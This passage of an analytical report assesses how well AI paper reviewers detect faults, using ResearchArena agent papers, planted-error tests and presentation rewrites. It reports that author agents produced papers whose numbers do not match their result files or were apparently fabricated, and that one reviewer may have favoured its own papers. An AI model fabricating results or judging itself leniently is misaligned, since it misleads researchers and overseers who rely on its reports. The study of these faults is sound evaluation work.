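The tool's scoring method also narrows the gap. It rates a paper on seven dimensions and combines the ratings with a linear regression fitted to ICLR scores. Regression predictions vary less than the scores they are fitted to, and with a correlation of about 0.4, they have only about 0.4 times the spread. Rescaling them to match the spread of ICLR scores would raise the gap from 0.25 to roughly 0.6, still far below 1.52.

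The tool gives no accept-or-reject decision, so Zhang and colleagues read every review and labelled its recommendation, counting a borderline accept as an accept. The tool recommended accepting 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. Its balanced accuracy is (76 + 48) / 2 = 62%, with a standard error of about 3 points, which isn't clearly worse than the 66% for human reviewers in the NeurIPS experiment. Its more obvious fault is leniency, since at ICLR 2025's acceptance rate of about 32%, it would recommend accepting 60% of all submissions.

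Human decisions are also a noisy standard. In the two-committee experiments at NeurIPS in 2014 and 2021, which Kim and colleagues cite, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. Even a perfect judge of quality would disagree with many such decisions.

The result also depends on which human judgement an operator checks the reviewers against. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers wrote more comments on weak ICLR and NeurIPS papers than on strong ones. GPT-5.5, running in the open-source system OpenAIReview, wrote more comments on the weaker paper in 83% of pairs. The figure was 94% when human review scores determined which papers were weak and 66% when acceptance decisions did, though the samples were small and the margins of error wide. The test also compared extreme groups, such as the 30 best-scoring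 papers against the 30 worst, which made the task easier than grading a normal batch. The papers date from 2021 and 2022, so the models may have memorised some of them.

The same experiment shows that a more critical reviewer isn't necessarily more discerning. Qwen3.6 wrote about 13 comments on each strong paper and 14 on each weak one, and picked out the weaker paper 62% of the time. Grok-4.1-Fast wrote about 2 comments on each strong paper and 7 on each weak one, and picked out the weaker paper 80% of the time.

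### Access to the files

The agents' papers in ResearchArena scored lower with the artifact-aware panel than with the manuscript-only Stanford tool. The mean fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code's papers, 0.42 for Codex's and 0.86 for Kimi Code's. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers who read only the manuscript overrate the papers. But the panel also used three different models and a different guideline, and those models could have given lower scores without opening any files.

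Splitting the drop by reviewer makes this problem visible. The table shows how far each panel member's mean score was from the Stanford tool's, calculated from the published means:

| Papers by | Claude Code as reviewer | Codex as reviewer | Kimi Code as reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | −0.85 | −2.55 | +0.75 |
| Codex | −0.93 | −1.03 | +0.77 |
| Kimi Code | −1.04 | −2.34 | +0.76 |

Kimi Code could open all the files, yet it scored every agent's papers about 0.76 points higher than the tool that couldn't open them. A panel of three reviewers like Kimi Code would have raised scores instead of lowering them.

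Zhang and colleagues report mismatches in 77% of Kimi Code's papers and 5% of Codex's. If access to the files had lowered the scores, Kimi Code's papers should have lost much more than Codex's. The difference is 0.11 points in Claude Code's reviews and 0.01 in Kimi Code's own. It is large only in Codex's reviews, at 1.31 points, and Codex is the reviewer that may have favoured its own papers. These differences have standard errors of up to about 0.35, so moderate deductions by the other two reviewers could have gone undetected.

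Comparing groups of papers by the same author controls for the change of reviewers, because the same reviewers scored both groups. Codex's papers on topics that needed a graphics card scored 0.66 points lower with the panel than with the Stanford tool, while its other papers scored 0.02 lower. The drops were 1.12 and 0.43 for Kimi Code, and 0.92 and 0.74 for Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can write polished papers in popular fields such as computer vision but find the experiments harder to run correctly. However, the Stanford tool's scale comes from a machine-learning conference, so the tool may just score other topics differently.

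A cleaner test gives the same reviewer a paper with and without its files. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) reports such a test, in which auditors looked for four common faults in AI-run research. Access to the logs and code made them significantly more accurate on all four. One fault is reporting only the best of many experiments, which auditors can detect from the logs because every run is recorded there. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) notes that a reviewer with only the text couldn't tell if an agent had made up all its ablation results.

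### What human inspectors found

Zhang and colleagues also inspected all 117 papers themselves. Two of them went through each paper together, along with its code, its results and all its AI reviews. They concentrated on integrity, since anyone can verify whether a number matches a file, and left novelty to the AI reviewers. They judged none of the papers good enough for a leading conference, but the Stanford tool had given 12 of them at least a 6, the score the researchers treat as ICLR's acceptance threshold.

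Besides finding false numbers, the inspectors judged the experiments too small to support the conclusions in 26% of Claude Code's papers, 41% of Codex's and 82% of Kimi Code's. Typical cases used one small dataset or one model where the claim needed several. One of Codex's papers drew its conclusions from a single vision model tested on one set of small images. A reviewer that only compares numbers with files would find little wrong with such a paper.

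The panel also missed that a data-cleaning paper by Claude Code closely resembled an existing study, without citing it or drawing a comparison with it. All three reviewers had instructions to search the literature, yet the paper averaged 5.33, one of the panel's higher scores. The panel and the Stanford tool also gave credit for honestly reported negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not do. The panel did so partly because its reviewers were following a guideline that such results can be significant.

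The inspectors had seen the AI reviews and knew that agents had written all the papers, so their verdict isn't fully independent. Mixing in some human-written papers without labels would have shown whether the inspectors applied the same standard to both. The developers of FARS recruited outside experts to review its papers and combined their reviews with an audit of the files. *FARS* (2026) explains that they did this because current AI reviewers can't reliably detect invented citations or methods that differ from the code.

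### Planted errors

Planted errors have a known answer, unlike human judgements, which can be disputed. Zubeldia and colleagues prepared one clean copy and three altered copies of each of their 30 papers. Each altered copy has four errors, one each in the citations, numbers, mathematics and general text. Across the three copies, each type of error appears once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. That makes 12 errors per paper, except for one paper that had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total is 357.

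A subtle numerical error might change 0.34 to 0.35 in the abstract, and a clear one might change −1.5 to −5.1. In a blatant one, the abstract reports on 140 dwarf galaxies when the paper studies 14. All the papers appeared after the models were trained, so the original versions could not have been in any reviewer's training data.

The clean copies help identify reviewers that object to everything, which would find many planted errors but also raise many false alarms. The false-alarm rates below are the share of a reviewer's objections to clean copies that AI judges or a program found clearly wrong. All values are percentages.

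| Model | Prompt | Errors found, astrophysics | False alarms, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False alarms, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5 | 8.7 | 63.9 | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 471 words | 68.9 | 17.1 | 76.1 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5,946 words | 61.3 | 3.4 | 81.1 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7 | 1.0 | 43.9 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 471 words | 52.5 | 19.3 | 65.9 | 10.9 |
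| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5,946 words | 53.3 | 5.2 | 72.2 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9 | 7.0 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 471 words | 20.9 | 27.3 | 48.9 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5,946 words | 37.3 | 5.6 | 51.1 | 22.7 |

With the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found five times as many errors in the astrophysics papers as Gemini 3.1 Pro. The longest prompt tripled the share of errors Gemini found in those papers but barely changed GPT-5.5's share. On the machine-learning papers, all three models found more errors with the longest prompt. The Stanford tool, which reads only a paper's first 15 pages, found 40.7% of the errors in the astrophysics papers.

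The 471-word prompt names the four kinds of error and gives brief examples. Reviewers found more errors with it than with the one-sentence prompt in every case, but false alarms on astrophysics rose to between 17% and 27%. Most of the extra false alarms concerned mathematics. Across the leading systems, 30% of mathematical objections were false for clean astrophysics papers and 67% for clean machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general objections.

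A reviewer's false-alarm rate can rise even when it raises fewer false alarms. On the machine-learning papers, GPT-5.5 raised 12 false alarms with the one-sentence prompt and 9 with the longest, but its rate rose because its total number of objections fell from 131 to 69. The false-alarm figures are also less certain than the detection figures, since the AI judges often disagreed about whether a general objection was valid, and no human checked them. Nor does the false-alarm rate measure how many objections are trivial. In a public trial of OpenAIReview, Nguyen and colleagues found that users complained most about false positives and nitpicks.

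The severity labels don't always match how hard an error is to find. In the machine-learning papers, the reviewers found 71% of the subtle errors in the general text, including typos. They found only 45% of the clear ones, such as a method description that contradicts the results, even though these matter far more for a grade.

A reviewer with access to a source may not use it. Claude Code could download the papers cited in the astrophysics manuscripts but never did, and it found at most 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, has to retrieve the cited papers, and it found 47%. A reviewer in an artifact-aware review could easily miss errors in the same way if it has the results file but doesn't read it.

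Using several models catches more errors than using one, but the models often miss the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. OpenAIReview found 71.6% of them with GPT-5.5, its best model, and 83.3% when they combined the findings of six models. If the models had missed errors independently, the six together would have missed fewer than 1%, not 17%. Some errors are probably hard for any reviewer, but a panel can't count on one member to catch what the others overlook.

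Averaging scores can also hide a fault that only one reviewer found. If one of three reviewers spots a false result and takes off four points, the mean falls by only 1.3. An operator who wants to catch errors should verify every reviewer's objections as well as averaging the scores.

### Is a lenient reviewer missing faults?

Gemini 3.1 Pro found the fewest planted errors of the three models and was also the most lenient on the 300 ICLR 2026 papers. In ResearchArena, Kimi Code gave the highest scores and flagged the fewest fabricated results, while Codex gave the lowest scores and flagged the most. Some leniency may therefore come from failing to notice problems.

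This is an inference from different models doing different tasks. With only three models in a comparison, ranking them by leniency and by missed errors would give the same order by chance one time in six. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also gave the ICLR papers the same median scores, although their successors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, differed by 24 percentage points in the share of astrophysics errors they found with the one-sentence prompt.

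A reviewer can also be strict without writing out a search for faults. Most of the language models that Leysen and colleagues tested typically wrote no reasoning before giving a rating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was one of these but was still strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned a little and was lenient.

Scoring the clean and altered copies of the same papers would test the idea directly. For a single planted error,

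average drop in score = chance of noticing it × points deducted once noticed

If two reviewers each deduct two points for every error they detect, one that detects 12% of errors would lower the score by an average of 0.24 points per error, and one that detects 60% would lower it by 1.2. Zubeldia and colleagues measured only detection. Recording scores as well would show whether a lenient reviewer misses errors or detects them but deducts little or nothing.

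The remedy for a lenient reviewer depends on why it is lenient. If it detects faults but deducts too little for them, anchor papers can correct its scores. If it misses the faults, the same correction brings its average down to the right level but takes the same number of points off sound and faulty papers. A reviewer that misses faults needs better instructions or tools that force it to check, or it needs to be replaced.

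### The same evidence, better presented

A reviewer should lower its score when the evidence gets worse and shouldn't raise the score much when only the wording improves. Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, tested the second requirement. They revised the papers' presentation but left the methods, experiments, figures and results unchanged. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across three reviewer models, and about three-quarters of the papers gained at least a point.

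Clearer writing deserves a somewhat higher score, but not that much higher. A single plain rewrite raised scores by only about 0.3 points, so ordinary polishing is a smaller concern than repeated revision. For papers with thin experiments, scores levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5, which suggests the reviewers still gave some weight to the evidence. The three models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, and newer models may react differently.

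A panel offers little protection because all three models rewarded the changes, and revisions made for one model also raised another's scores. Yang and colleagues observed this effect in human-written papers, but an author agent that revises its paper in response to AI reviews could produce it unintentionally.

An operator can look for this bias by having a model outside the panel reword some papers without changing their content, then sending both versions to the reviewers. If rewording raises a paper's score as much as inserting a blatant error lowers it, the scores depend too much on presentation.

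### Choosing a check

The right check depends on what the scores are for. If they are meant to predict a conference's decisions, the operator should compare them with decisions on papers newer than the model's training data. Perfect agreement isn't achievable, so the operator should judge the result against how well one human reviewer or committee predicts another's verdict. The comparison should also include papers near the pass mark, because telling the best papers from the worst is much easier.

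Planted errors are more useful if the main worry is false results, and they are fairly cheap. Zubeldia and colleagues spent about $930 in model fees on both sets of papers, including judging. With 100 planted errors, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is small enough to reveal a gap like the one between Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not to separate two models of similar ability.

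To test artifact-aware reviewers, the operator can change a number in the paper to a plausible value that does not match the results file. Only a reviewer that opens the file can find the error. The operator can then run the same reviewer on the same papers without the files to measure how much file access helps.

Checking whether a reviewer judges novelty or significance well takes people who know the field, because planted errors can't test this. Expert checks are especially important when authors will use the reviews to improve their work. In Kim and colleagues' study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms for correctness, importance and evidence. Rating each criticism separately showed differences that a comparison of overall scores would have missed. On the three standards combined, GPT-5.2's criticisms did better than those of each paper's best human reviewer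 (60.0% against 48.2%), although the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms.

When the scores are used to rank author agents, human inspectors should examine a random sample of each agent's papers without knowing which agent wrote them or how the AI reviewers judged them. A small sample can reveal common faults but can't rule out rare ones. Even if 20 papers from one agent all match their files, up to about 14% of that agent's papers could still contain a mismatch.
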